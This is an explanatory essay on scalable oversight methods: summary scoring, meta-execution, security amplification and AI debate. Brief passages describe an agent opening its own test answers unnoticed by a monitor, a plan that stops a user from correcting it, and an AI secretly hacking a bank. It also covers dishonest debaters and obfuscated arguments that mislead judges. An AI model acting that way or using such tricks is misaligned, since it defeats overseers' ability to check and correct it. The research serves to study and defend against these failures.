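Layered summaries may also help people keep up with research that AI agents produce faster than anyone can read it. Bowkis and colleagues propose going further with *compactification*, in which an agent periodically writes a few new research outputs that capture what the whole body of work has established. A second agent receives only these outputs and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. Developers could use the accuracy of its predictions as a score and train the first agent to raise it. Human reviewers would then have fewer outputs to check and fewer correlated findings to combine.

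An agent could instead pick out the most important existing papers, but people would have to trust its choice. Compactification at least gives them a number to look at. Bowkis and colleagues propose compactification for future research and have not tested it.

The score would need a baseline. If the second agent predicts 170 of 200 conclusions correctly from ten new papers but could have guessed 150 of them from general knowledge, the papers added only 20 correct predictions. Wu and colleagues ran into this problem when they used questions about books to test their summaries, because GPT-3 did extremely well without seeing any summary.

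A high score also wouldn't show that the research is right. The second agent predicts what the papers concluded, so a compactification that accurately repeats a mistake the papers share scores well. One anomalous result among 200 papers counts for only half a percentage point of the score, even if that result should stop a deployment. And training could favor wording that helps another model make predictions but is hard for people to follow, so developers should test the new papers on human readers as well.

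Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, score ordinary summaries in a similar way. A model turns the source into questions at several levels, from the main points down to details. If a level has *N* questions and the summary makes *k* of them answerable, its distortion at that level is

*D* = *N* − *k*.

Gong and colleagues also work out how short a summary with that distortion could be. They count the words needed to state the fact behind each question, sort these counts from shortest to longest (*R*₁, *R*₂ and so on), and add up the first *k*:

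*R*(*N* − *k*) = *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₖ

A summary that answers 14 of 20 questions has a distortion of 6, and its length can be compared with the total for the 14 shortest facts. This would show the official the level of detail at which a summary starts to fail. But a model chooses the questions, and all those at a given level count equally. If that model also treats old pipes as a minor point of local history, it may include no question about them, and a summary could omit them without hurting its score.

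### Why a summary can read as familiar

A summary can leave out whatever made the original unusual, and so resemble the material an evaluator judges well. An odd fact takes more words to explain than an ordinary one, so it is harder to fit within a length limit. The summarizer may also replace it with something more typical, as with the marriage proposal.

Wu and colleagues saw both effects. Raters reported that the model's summaries of books set in imaginary worlds left out key details of how those worlds differ from ours. In another test, Wu and colleagues renamed many characters in a *Harry Potter* book, including Voldemort. The model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort", a name it had learned in training.

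Some summaries leave out unusual details on purpose. *Hodoscope* (2026), a method for finding misbehavior by AI agents, has a model describe each action in about ten words and its likely motive in about ten more. The model is instructed to use generic phrases such as "read lines from a source file", so that the same action in two projects gets nearly the same description. This makes it practical to compare large numbers of actions, but an agent that opens a file containing the answers to its own test could get the same description as one that opens an ordinary file.

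A page of plain prose about household costs resembles the budget papers the official has read for years, so they may judge the page itself correctly. But they can't reliably judge whether it fairly represents a study of water treatment. An audit that tested the official only on summaries would find a low error rate and miss this problem.

### Safeguards, and how well they work

Links from a summary to its sources let the evaluator check what the summary says, or open a part that it mentions but doesn't show. They don't help with anything the summary never mentions. *Semantic Compression Trees* (2026) tested a related problem, in which a system looked for the answer to a question by starting from one- or two-sentence summaries of whole papers and working downward. The system chose the wrong paper for four out of five questions, and no later step could correct that. Searching the original passages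 directly and using summaries only within the chosen paper looked more promising. If someone had thought of pipes as a possible issue, the official could likewise search all ninety studies for the word "pipes".

Giving the summarizer source text seems to help more than asking it for citations. Ou and Lapata passed key sentences from the original up to the next level of summarizing, along with the summaries. This raised the share of correct claims from 59% to 73%, but when the extracts replaced the summaries, the share fell to 49%. Citations were the least effective way to choose the source text. These percentages come from a hand check of only one novel, so the exact figures mean little, but automatic comparisons with human-written summaries of many books and court cases also favored using both summaries and extracts.

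In Lee and colleagues' experiment, asking the summarizer to keep qualifications lowered the rate of changed judgments from 31.5% to 21.2% on the filings. On transcripts of calls with investors, where the summaries had lost less context to begin with, the rate fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%. In a more elaborate version, an agent took summaries by two different models, checked their disagreements against the source and picked the better summary. The agent could not edit the summaries, because edits had tended to make them worse in early trials. This version lowered the rates to 19.5% on filings and 19.9% on transcripts, but the rate for filings was still nearly three times the 7.0% from rereading.

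A summary can also keep a claim but drop the warning attached to it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) therefore recommends a separate field, kept with each claim, that records whether anyone has verified it.

Evaluators can also tell the summarizer what they want to know. Wu and colleagues added a question to every step of the process and asked for either an answer or a summary of the relevant information. In a small test, the resulting book summaries contained correct answers to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. But the whole process has to run again for each question. The official might do this for the few questions that could decide the matter, such as whether the cost estimate applies to this town.

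Looking for omissions after summarizing has worked less well. *ReadingMachine* (2026) describes a system that searches for insights missing from its summaries and puts them back. The number of missing insights stayed high and tended to rise from one pass to the next, partly because the strict check could count an insight as missing when the summary had absorbed it into a more general statement. The system also rewrote its summaries from scratch on each pass, which could undo earlier repairs.

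*ConCise* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds for avoiding such rewriting. If a system adds new notes without compressing the old ones again, each fact passes through only one lossy step, so a detail's chance of surviving stays at 0.9, for example, instead of falling to 0.73. However, the notes eventually grow too long for the evaluator to read. The originals are also worth keeping available. In tests of long-term memory for conversations, *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) found that models answered about 43% of questions correctly from verbatim excerpts and about 29% from extracted notes.

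Reading originals at random is the only one of these safeguards that can reveal omissions nobody thought to look for. It does little for a single decision, because if the official reads three random pages of the twenty-five-page report, there is a 12% chance that page 21 is among them. Over many reports, random reading shows how often the summaries fail, although finding rare omissions takes a sample of hundreds, as in the audit described earlier.

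The sample has to come from summaries that raised no suspicion, but Anthropic's reviewers sampled only users whose summaries looked suspicious. Sumers and colleagues explain that having people read unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at that scale. Neither reason applies to ninety published studies, so the official could pay a chemist to read a few of them in full.

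## Restricting evaluators to very small or abstract inputs

Even a one-page summary or a paragraph has room for a persuasive falsehood. Paul Christiano, who helped devise iterated amplification, asked how little an evaluator would have to see before nobody could mislead them. In a blog post of 26 October 2016, he proposed showing each evaluator only small parts of the material in isolation, with everything else hidden behind labels. Another post, published by April 2018, added a mathematical argument for why this might work and a guess at how small the inputs would have to be.

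### Arguments that fool every copy

Christiano worried about *attacks*, messages that make a normally cooperative person stop cooperating, such as a threat, a trick, or a clever argument for sabotaging the work. Voting among ten copies of the same person removes random lapses, but an argument that persuades one copy will persuade all ten. A model that learns to imitate the person inherits the same weakness.

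*Security amplification* means combining many evaluators into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an input on which the evaluator behaves badly. Each round of amplification should multiply that difficulty, since adding a fixed amount each time would take too many rounds. The method also has to work without anyone discovering the attacks, because the attacker may be cleverer than the defenders. Security amplification does not help an evaluator who often fails on random inputs.

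*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (William Saunders, 2018) distinguished two kinds of evaluator that readers of Christiano's work tended to confuse. A *high-bandwidth evaluator* has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much of the input as the time allows. The official's helpers, who each read a page of the report, are high-bandwidth evaluators. A *low-bandwidth evaluator* can read only inputs from a small fixed set. This restriction applies to helpers' replies as well as the original question, though the evaluator may pass material along without looking at it.

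Saunders thought that people found the scheme plausible because they pictured high-bandwidth evaluators and also counted Christiano's optimism in its favor. That optimism was mostly about the low-bandwidth version, which is harder to make work. But the high-bandwidth version becomes less secure as workers are added, because more copies make it more likely that one will encounter an attack, and a corrupted copy can pass the attack to the others in its replies.

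### Judging an argument without reading it

Christiano's procedure for low-bandwidth evaluators, *meta-execution*, stores everything in messages. Each message consists of a short text and labels that point to other messages or to other workers. A worker sees the text and the labels, but not what the labels point to. The worker can open a label, start a new worker, send a worker a question, or finish by replying. Opening a label or asking a question uses one operation from a budget, which might be a billion operations for the whole task, and workers who delegate must hand over part of their budget.

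One of Christiano's examples is the question "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" Suppose the official's assistant has argued as follows:

- [a] The new treatment is cheap in every town with modern pipes.
- [b] This town has a modern treatment plant.
- [x] The new treatment is cheap in this town.

Someone reading quickly might accept this, because "modern" appears in both premises. A meta-execution could go like this:

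1. The evaluator sees only the question with its three labels. It starts a worker for each label and asks what form the statement has.
2. The replies are "every [c] is [d]", "[e] is [f]" and "[g] is [h]".
3. The evaluator knows that the conclusion follows if [c] matches [f], [e] matches [g], and [d] matches [h]. It sends each pair to a new worker and asks whether the two mean the same.
4. The worker with [c] and [f] finds "a town with modern pipes" and "a town with a modern treatment plant", and replies that they differ. The others reply that their pairs match.
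5. The evaluator answers that [x] does not follow.

The evaluator who gave the verdict never learned that the argument was about water, so no eloquent passage about water could have influenced it. A worker still had to read two short phrases. In the strictest version, even those phrases would be split up, with a separate worker answering questions about each word. Replies can be split up too. If a reply should be a number, for example, the system can ask whether it is zero, then whether it is odd or even, and continue with yes-or-no questions until it has determined the number.

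This argument was easy to check because its flaw was a mismatch between two terms. The assistant's real argument was that a study found modest costs, so costs here will be modest. The town will never match the studied towns exactly, so the evaluator would have to judge whether the difference between [c] and [f] matters for [d], which requires some knowledge of pipes.

### Three kinds of attack

Christiano considered how meta-execution would handle several attacks, beginning with a phrase, such as "not playing solitaire", that makes an evaluator fail when it reads it. If the input contains the phrase, its words can be split among different workers so that none of them reads the whole phrase. A worker might still happen to write the phrase while processing something else, but if workers choose their wording partly at random, an attacker would find it hard to cause this deliberately. If the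 harmful phrase were as common as "one more", though, workers could not avoid encountering it.

An argument that persuades people without giving them a good reason is harder to stop, because somebody eventually has to evaluate it. In meta-execution, that evaluation leaves a record of steps, such as "I concluded that [x] followed from [a] and [b]". Another evaluator can judge from the record, without seeing the content, whether those steps should have convinced anyone. If a single step was misleading, the group can divide it further.

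A very good attack might survive all of this. The argument would convince the evaluator, the record of the evaluation would look sound to the next evaluator, and so on at every level. More rounds of amplification would not make such an argument harder for an attacker to find. Christiano could not think of a plausible example that was also plainly wrong, and wondered whether an argument that passed every such review should count as an attack at all. That reply is not very reassuring, since such arguments may exist even if a person cannot think of one.

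Some intuitive judgments can't be broken into smaller parts, because people make them within seconds and can't explain how. An otherwise sensible person may also respond irrationally to a disturbing thought experiment. Christiano suggested asking about many random variants of such a case and treating the intuitive answer as one piece of evidence. An attack that depends on particular details would then often fail, but one that exploits the intuition itself could still succeed.

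### Why the simplest attack might be too complex

The general argument for security amplification needs a measure of how complex a question is. Let *k*ₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one evaluator, and *k*₀ the complexity below which the group no longer divides questions. Christiano hopes that *k*ₐ > *k*₀. The group could then divide any question of complexity *k*ₐ until all its pieces were simpler than the simplest attack, and therefore safe. An attack on the group would have to be more complex than the simplest attack on one evaluator. If developers repeatedly built groups out of such groups, the simplest attack would become more complex each time, until no attacker could find one.

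This works only if every question above *k*₀ divides into strictly simpler ones and every question below it is safe. The group must also behave well whenever all its members do.

To define complexity, Christiano imagines a person who picks questions at random, using strategies that are themselves picked at random. The person might type random characters or ask about something that happened to them. Half the time, they pick a random question, imagine somebody answering it, and choose one of the subquestions that come up. If μ(*Q*) is the probability that this process produces question *Q*, the complexity of *Q* is

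*k*(*Q*) = −log μ(*Q*).

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million tries has about 20.

A procedure or an attacker produces a whole distribution of questions, η. Its complexity is the largest value, over all questions, of

log (η(*Q*) / μ(*Q*)).

This measures roughly how many questions somebody would have to draw from μ to get one that could pass as a draw from η. If the largest ratio between a question's frequency under η and its frequency under μ is 1,024, the complexity of η is 10 bits and the number of draws is about 1,000. A single unusual question can make the maximum ratio very large, so Christiano suggests a variant that ignores a small share of η.

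The ratio inside the logarithm is the same kind of frequency ratio as ρ, which limited how far the official's error rate could rise. A distribution with a complexity of *k* bits makes no question more than 2ᵏ times as frequent, so ρ = 2ᵏ. In the earlier example, ρ was 50, which corresponds to about 5.6 bits.

Earlier, μ was the mix of questions that people ordinarily meet. That mix contains hardly any questions like "do [c] and [f] mean the same?", so ρ could be infinite. Christiano's μ instead includes subquestions from the start, which keeps ρ finite. But people's ordinary record of good judgment is then little evidence of how well they do on μ, so a developer would have to test them on it.

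### Five bits for each subquestion

Christiano's argument that subquestions are simpler than their parents depends on different questions sharing the same subquestions. For example, "when did [a] happen?" could come up in answering whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression or whether [a] resulted from the Spanish flu.

Suppose each question has *N* subquestions, and the subquestion *Q*′ comes up under several parents *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on. The random process arrives at *Q*′ through the parent *Qᵢ* if it uses the subquestion strategy (probability 1/2), draws *Qᵢ* (probability μ(*Qᵢ*)), and then chooses *Q*′ from the *N* subquestions (probability 1/*N*). Other strategies can also produce *Q*′, so adding up over the parents gives

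μ(*Q*′) > Σ μ(*Qᵢ*) / 2*N*.

The subquestion is simpler than its parent *Q* if μ(*Q*′) is greater than μ(*Q*). The bound guarantees this when μ(*Q*) is at most 1/(2*N*) of the parents' total probability. A person who saw only the subquestion should have at most a 1 in 2*N* chance of guessing its parent. With *N* = 16, the limit is 1 in 32, or 2⁻⁵, so each subquestion must discard about 5 bits of information about its parent.

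Suppose "when did [a] happen?" has 100 parents, each with a probability of one in a million. Their total probability is 10⁻⁴, and dividing it by 32 gives a lower bound of about 3.1 in a million for the subquestion. The subquestion is therefore at least three times as likely as any one parent, and its complexity is at most 18.3 bits, compared with 19.9 for each parent. With only ten parents, the bound would be 0.31 in a million, which is too low to show that the subquestion is simpler. It might still be simpler, for instance because people often ask it directly.

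The necessary loss also grows with the number of subquestions, *N*. It is log₂(2*N*) bits, which is 3 bits for four subquestions and about 7.6 bits for a hundred.

The evaluator therefore gives up information to get familiar questions. "Do [c] and [f] mean the same?" could come from thousands of arguments, so it reveals little about its parent and easily meets the condition. "Would eighty-year-old pipes make this treatment cost more?" reveals nearly everything about its parent. The argument doesn't guarantee that this question is any simpler, but it is the one that would expose the flaw in the official's report.

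The system as a whole still has access to the full material through the labels, but a worker has to decide to open the right ones.

Christiano wrote of this definition, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use". A better analysis might include a way of dividing questions so that any small set of subquestions leads back to a much larger set of parents. That would prevent an attacker from hiding in a small cluster of odd questions that come up only in connection with one another. Christiano left that analysis for later.

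### Ten words, or two

Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and felt "pretty unsafe" about a set of 10³⁰. Between those numbers Christiano did not know where attacks would appear. Saunders translated both into inputs of different kinds:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
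| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Any pixels in 16 shades of gray | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The first row assumes that each word adds about 2.6 bits, because typical English is very predictable. An arbitrary word from a vocabulary of 10,000 adds about 13 bits. The safe limit is therefore ten words if the evaluator sees only common phrases, and two if an attacker can choose any words.

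The question "Is the cost estimate sound for a town with old pipes?" has eleven words and is not a common phrase, so it would probably be too long for the safe set. The judges in Ought's experiment on film reviews read the claim plus up to 400 characters (about 70 words) of quotations and rebuttals, so even their inputs were well past the size that Christiano considered unsafe.

An advantage of a finite set is that people can search it for attacks. Someone who writes a candidate question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, writes roughly 200,000 a year, so ten people write 2 million. Christiano suspected that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. If so, a year's work by the ten would be equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random questions, which makes a test of 100 million look feasible. If the set contains no attacks,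 even a more capable attacker can't find one there.

The search is less conclusive, because a team can find nothing without having checked every question. Its result shows that attacks are rare or hard for that team to recognize. Christiano's figures are also intuitions about one kind of failure, in which a person turns against the task. Far fewer than ten words can cause a plain mistake, such as accepting a wrong claim about chlorine.

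### Skills that work only on whole sentences

Wei Dai's objection, in a post also published by April 2018, starts from translation. A skilled translator has learned from years of reading sentences in context. Most of that knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that the translator can't state it and can use it only by reading a sentence and seeing what comes to mind. A procedure that never shows anyone the whole sentence can't draw on this knowledge, however cleverly it divides the sentence, because the translator can't access the knowledge in parts.

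Christiano accepted this and proposed to go on dividing tasks anyway. Translations would get worse, and after enough rounds the group might know no French at all and have to rely on advice such as consulting a dictionary. Christiano described the result as an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions. On this view, the approach depends on whether enough copies of such an evaluator could still learn to do anything, given access to outside information. If so, the group could relearn French by working out how to use dictionaries, texts and human translators safely.

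Dai thought the loss extended beyond French, because understanding a request and knowing what it means to be helpful may also depend on tacit knowledge. A person with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so evaluators who see only fragments would take instructions too literally without realizing it. Learning these things from outside experts brings back the original problem, because an expert who sees large pieces may be exposed to an attack, and the group could then learn from someone already corrupted. If the expert sees only small pieces, the group can't draw on the expert's tacit knowledge.

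Christiano called this objection reasonable but not decisive, and agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities. He replied that a limited system can make mistakes and still be trying to help. Dai gave the example of an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, unaware that its user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence, which further amplification could fix as long as the system kept accepting correction.

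This defense is more convincing for an AI assistant than for a judge. A well-intentioned assistant can ask again or undo a mistake. But when a judge's verdict trains or approves another system, a well-intentioned wrong verdict does as much harm as any other wrong verdict. Experts also rely partly on intuition to decide whether a body of studies supports a recommendation for a particular town.

Other critics doubted that a group could understand complicated ideas if each member held only a part. One predicted that a scientist who joined a long investigation would spend a week absorbing what others had found and have no time left to add anything. Christiano replied that workers could pass around an object such as "the theory that satisfies both [A] and [B]", with one person responsible for [A] and another for [B]. He argued that anything people can write down formally can be distributed this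 way, and asked for examples of scientific understanding that could not. The central disagreement is over how much of an expert's judgment can be made explicit.

Christiano's best evidence that tacit skills can become explicit, in a passage Saunders quotes, came from a game about pictures. Two players disagree about what an image shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, supports this with a claim about the lines that form an ear, and continues to simpler claims. If they come to disagree about a single pixel, the judge can look at that pixel. Christiano played three rounds, thought an honest player could win quite easily, and concluded that a low-bandwidth group could probably classify images.

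Three rounds are very little evidence. The players could also see the entire picture, so they did the perceiving that the judge was not allowed to do. A low-bandwidth judge may well be able to check a skilled person's explicit reasons, but a group in which nobody sees the entire picture would have to find those reasons first.

### The evaluator as a table of answers

Saunders pointed out that a lookup table could replace anyone who is allowed to see only a finite set of inputs. A developer would show the person every input once, record the replies, and look them up afterwards. Anyone who doubts that copies of such a table could do a task should therefore also doubt that low-bandwidth evaluators could. At 30 seconds per answer, filling a table with 10⁸ entries would take about 830,000 hours, or a little over 400 years of full-time work. That is a lot of work but imaginable, while filling a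 table with 10³⁰ entries is impossible.

The comparison to a table weakens one of the main reasons for using a human evaluator, which is that people, unlike a table, bring common sense to a task when they can see what it is about. Saunders concluded that people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, including about hard philosophical questions, and the AI would learn that method instead of learning to reason from humans. With high-bandwidth evaluators, people could leave part of this work to the good judgment of whoever received a well-prepared summary.

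Christiano regarded a table of human answers as far more expressive than anything a programmer could write by hand. A small set of questions and answers that was enough for all reasoning would also be valuable because people could study it and verify the system built on it. If amplification worked well, Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that it would use a set like this that people understood, and that otherwise it would use a messy one learned from people.

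### Harmless questions that add up to a harmful procedure

The whole can be unsafe even if every piece is safe. In Christiano's example, a group first asks "What does the user want?" and gets an approximate description of the user's values. It then asks which behavior is best according to those values, treating the description as complete. Each question is harmless on its own, and no worker has to be corrupted, but the best plan for an approximate set of values could include stopping the user from correcting them.

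Something similar could happen to the official's report. If one worker asks what the official looks for in a report, and another asks which wording best fits that description, honest answers to both would produce a report designed to win approval, whether or not it was correct.

To fix this, Christiano proposed changing the question so that workers don't forget where the values came from. They would ask what to do *given that* a certain description is their best guess about what the user wants. This gives a worker a reason to check with the user and to reject a plan that would prevent correction. The difference is easy to miss. Dai and Saunders had both misread Christiano's original example, and Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers had too.

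Christiano conceded that workers would need to understand which kinds of question are dangerous, and that being sensible would not be enough. The low-bandwidth design makes this difficult, because a worker who sees only "what is best according to [v]?" can't tell whether [v] is somebody's settled instructions or a rough guess. Whoever designs the division therefore has to get it right in advance. One critic complained that the scheme moves the problem of making AI safe into the rules for combining many small computations, where it seems just as hard.

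### Whether anyone has tried it

Christiano later added a note to the 2016 post in which he still calls the basic approach plausible but says "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He doesn't give a reason there, though the translation example would be a sufficient one.

Low-bandwidth evaluators may also be unable to produce systems as capable as those trained without such limits. In a later discussion, one safety researcher thought they probably couldn't, and preferred to let evaluators see more and filter out the strange inputs. The other participant recalled that Christiano had been evenly divided between low and high bandwidth. Saunders became more nervous about the whole approach after realizing that it relied on low-bandwidth evaluators, but still thought the high-bandwidth version was worth studying. If people can't divide tasks into 15-minute pieces, they can't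 divide them into ten-word pieces either.

Christiano had spent part of a summer trying out meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer, and came away more optimistic about judging things abstractly but with doubts about whether it was a practical way to automate programming. The 2016 post also proposed two experiments that need no advanced AI. In one, people would evaluate arguments both directly and through meta-execution, to see which is more accurate. In the other, the experimenters would choose a simple idea and test whether a group can make decisions without any member ever encountering that idea, even when an adversary writes the inputs.

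Nobody appears to have published either experiment. A reader later searched the forum LessWrong, found one passing mention of security amplification or meta-execution in three years, and asked why discussion had died down. The million-step solution of the Towers of Hanoi does not substitute for these experiments, because nobody was trying to mislead the workers.

Researchers could cheaply run a small version of the accuracy experiment today, using arguments with known flaws. Half the judges would read the full text. The rest would see the same steps with the subject matter replaced by labels, and could open a label to see what it stood for when they needed to. The results should separate flaws of form, like the confusion of pipes with plants, from flaws that take knowledge of the subject to notice. Labels might well make flaws of form easier to catch and the others harder. A record of which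 labels judges opened before they got an answer right would also show how much they needed to see.

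## Letting opposing debaters choose which piece is judged

A worker in meta-execution has to decide which labels to open without knowing what is behind them, and may never open the one that matters. Debate gives that decision to an AI system that has read everything and wins by finding a fault. In this method, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer, a human evaluator decides who won, and developers train both systems on the result.

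### One branch of the tree

In *recursive debate*, one debater supports a claim with several subclaims. The opponent picks one to dispute, and the first debater supports it with smaller subclaims. This repeats until the disputed subclaim is small enough for the evaluator to judge, and that judgment decides who wins the debate.

Suppose the official's assistant has to defend its recommendation against an opponent that has also read the report and its sources:

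1. The assistant supports the recommendation with four subclaims: the new treatment is safe, it works, the town can afford it, and the staff can run it. The opponent disputes the cost.
2. The assistant supports the cost estimate with four more: a study found modest costs, the study is sound, prices have not risen since, and this town resembles the towns in the study. The opponent disputes the resemblance.
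3. The assistant says that the towns have similar populations, similar water, similar weather and pipes of similar age. The opponent disputes the pipes and cites page 21.

The official only has to compare one sentence on page 21 with the study's description of its towns. If each claim splits into four subclaims, a tree with three levels ends in 4³ = 64 small questions, and one with ten levels ends in more than a million. In both cases, the debate reaches only one of those questions. In Ought's experiment, by contrast, judges had to assess every step of an argument.

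The official can skip the other 63 questions only because the opponent wanted to win and could have disputed any of them. This shortcut therefore depends on the opponent being able to tell which branch contains the fault.

The last question can concern something outside the output. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over a large change to a program that narrows to which version of a software library the production system uses. A person can look that up without understanding the change.

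### What "the iceberg" means

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, and the other defended a worse answer by whatever means worked. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge must say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The goal was for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

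Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or went back to the most appealing part of the case. Barnes and colleagues then made the debates recursive and limited each argument to 250 characters and between two and four claims. Debaters had to defend one claim at a time, but they could still change what its words meant.

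One debate was about an iceberg with an air bubble in it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and air together, and only the displacement of the ice alone increases. The dishonest debater could claim to have meant the ice alone if the honest debater disputed the increase, and the ice and air together if the honest debater disputed the spill. Exposing the switch took more words than the limit allowed, and judges often missed it.

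Barnes and colleagues' remedy is *cross-examination*. The system saves a copy of each debater at the moment it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which does not know which branch the debate has taken, and can show the answers to the judge. This leaves the dishonest debater in the iceberg debate with poor options:

- If the copy says that it meant the ice alone, the honest debater disputes the spill, because water spills only if the total displacement increases.
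- If it says that it meant ice and air, the honest debater disputes the sinking, because the air escapes and does not sink.
- If it answers differently on different occasions or refuses to answer, the honest debater shows that to the judge.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so human debaters had to imitate the rule. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the round where the ambiguous words first appeared and replayed the debate from there. Another proposal was to have a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds answer the question.

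Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples, but they do not report how often judges chose correctly with it. They also suspected that the rules might leave debaters with no stable best strategy, since each would want to be unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with copies of itself. According to AISI, more recent human debate experiments have not used cross-examination, and someone still needs to replicate its benefit.

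Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list further repairs. True subclaims can add up to a misleading argument, as in the claim about the reviewer who was glad that a film had spread. In every round, a debater can therefore also choose to dispute which answer to the main question is better, given the subclaims. Another repair changes the scoring. If the honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest one says 99.99%, the dishonest estimate looks better 98% of the time. Debaters therefore receive a score for the accuracy of their probabilities, averaged over many debates, instead of a win or loss.

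### A flaw that neither debater can find

None of these repairs helps when the honest debater doesn't know where the mistake is. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument with many steps in which no one in the debate can find the faulty step.

Their illustration asks whether RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long, has any prime factors smaller than itself. It does, but nobody knows what they are. The honest debater runs a test that shows that the number has factors without finding them, and defends the test in two steps:

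- A certain lemma is true.
- The lemma implies that the test is always right when it says that a number has factors.

The dishonest debater picks a number X such that a factor seems as likely to lie below it as above it, and argues:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.
- It therefore has none.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two statements is false but cannot tell which, because anyone who could reliably tell could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step of the honest proof must be wrong, though it is hard to say which. Both can then keep splitting their steps. A judge who follows one branch to its end always finds a correct statement in the honest argument, and almost always finds one in the dishonest argument too.

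Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest debater could probably convince a judge that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. Honest and dishonest arguments about physics were harder to tell apart. Barnes once argued both sides of a question about how far water would squirt from two pipes. The jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual-motion machine, but Barnes could not find the mistake in an opposing argument based on Bernoulli's principle. Honest arguments were also long. Two had about 30 steps each with less than half the tree written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a step to side with the honest debater.

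Such arguments are easy to construct. To defend a false claim *F*, a debater picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and argues both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". The first step is wrong if *A* is false, and the second is wrong if *A* is true. Splitting each step in the same way gives four steps, one of them false, and after twenty rounds there is one false step among about a million. An opponent who can only guess which branch to follow would need around a million debates to find it, so debate saves no work over checking every step.

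Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support only arguments short enough that a search would find a single flaw, or robust enough that the conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong. They think neither kind is available for many important decisions. Experts can be 90% sure of far more than they can prove to a layperson in checkable steps, because much of their knowledge is tacit.

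Earlier proofs showed that, in theory, debate can give a judge with limited time correct answers even when the full argument is exponentially long. But those proofs assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) removed that assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, with protocols in which the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation. As their later paper explains, these protocols require debaters to write out the full argument in a form people can judge. For a program, that means explaining every part so completely that the explanation already answers any plausible criticism. This rules out obfuscation but gives up the advantage of exploring only one branch.

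### Giving each subclaim a probability

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the recursion but no longer asks the opponent to find the flaw. The opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover, who makes the argument, then has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong. It works as follows:

1. The prover answers a question yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover receives a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
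2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and these determine a probability for each subclaim.
4. A random draw from those probabilities labels each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the current claim would then hold. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
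5. The prover chooses the subclaim whose probability seems most wrong, and steps 2 to 5 repeat for that subclaim.
6. At the last level, the human evaluator's answer replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes rise each round. Step 4 penalizes an estimator who calls a claim unlikely and then accepts everything that supports it.

Suppose a dishonest prover divides a claim into sixteen subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can answer that exactly one is false and that each has a 1 in 16 chance of being false. This implies that the whole claim is false, which agrees with the estimator's low probability for it. The prover then has to choose a subclaim that the estimator considers 15/16 likely to be true. If it says this probability is too low, it gains 1/16 in the fifteen cases where the subclaim is true and loses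 15/16 in the one case where it is false. Its average gain is zero, and the estimator never had to find the false subclaim. Similarly, a code reviewer who can't point to a bug in a program without tests can still say that it probably has one and ask for more evidence.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem has two halves. The first concerns an honest prover who can answer every question in its tree and whose argument is stable, in a sense explained below. With *d* levels and a stability of ρ, this prover earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any estimator, however powerful. The second half says that for any prover there is an estimator, with somewhat more computing power, who holds the prover's average reward to at most

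Pr(prover answers correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a small amount that the estimator can reduce by computing more. A prover who is right 80% of the time can therefore get at most 80% of the honest reward, plus η. Under these assumptions, answering correctly pays best.

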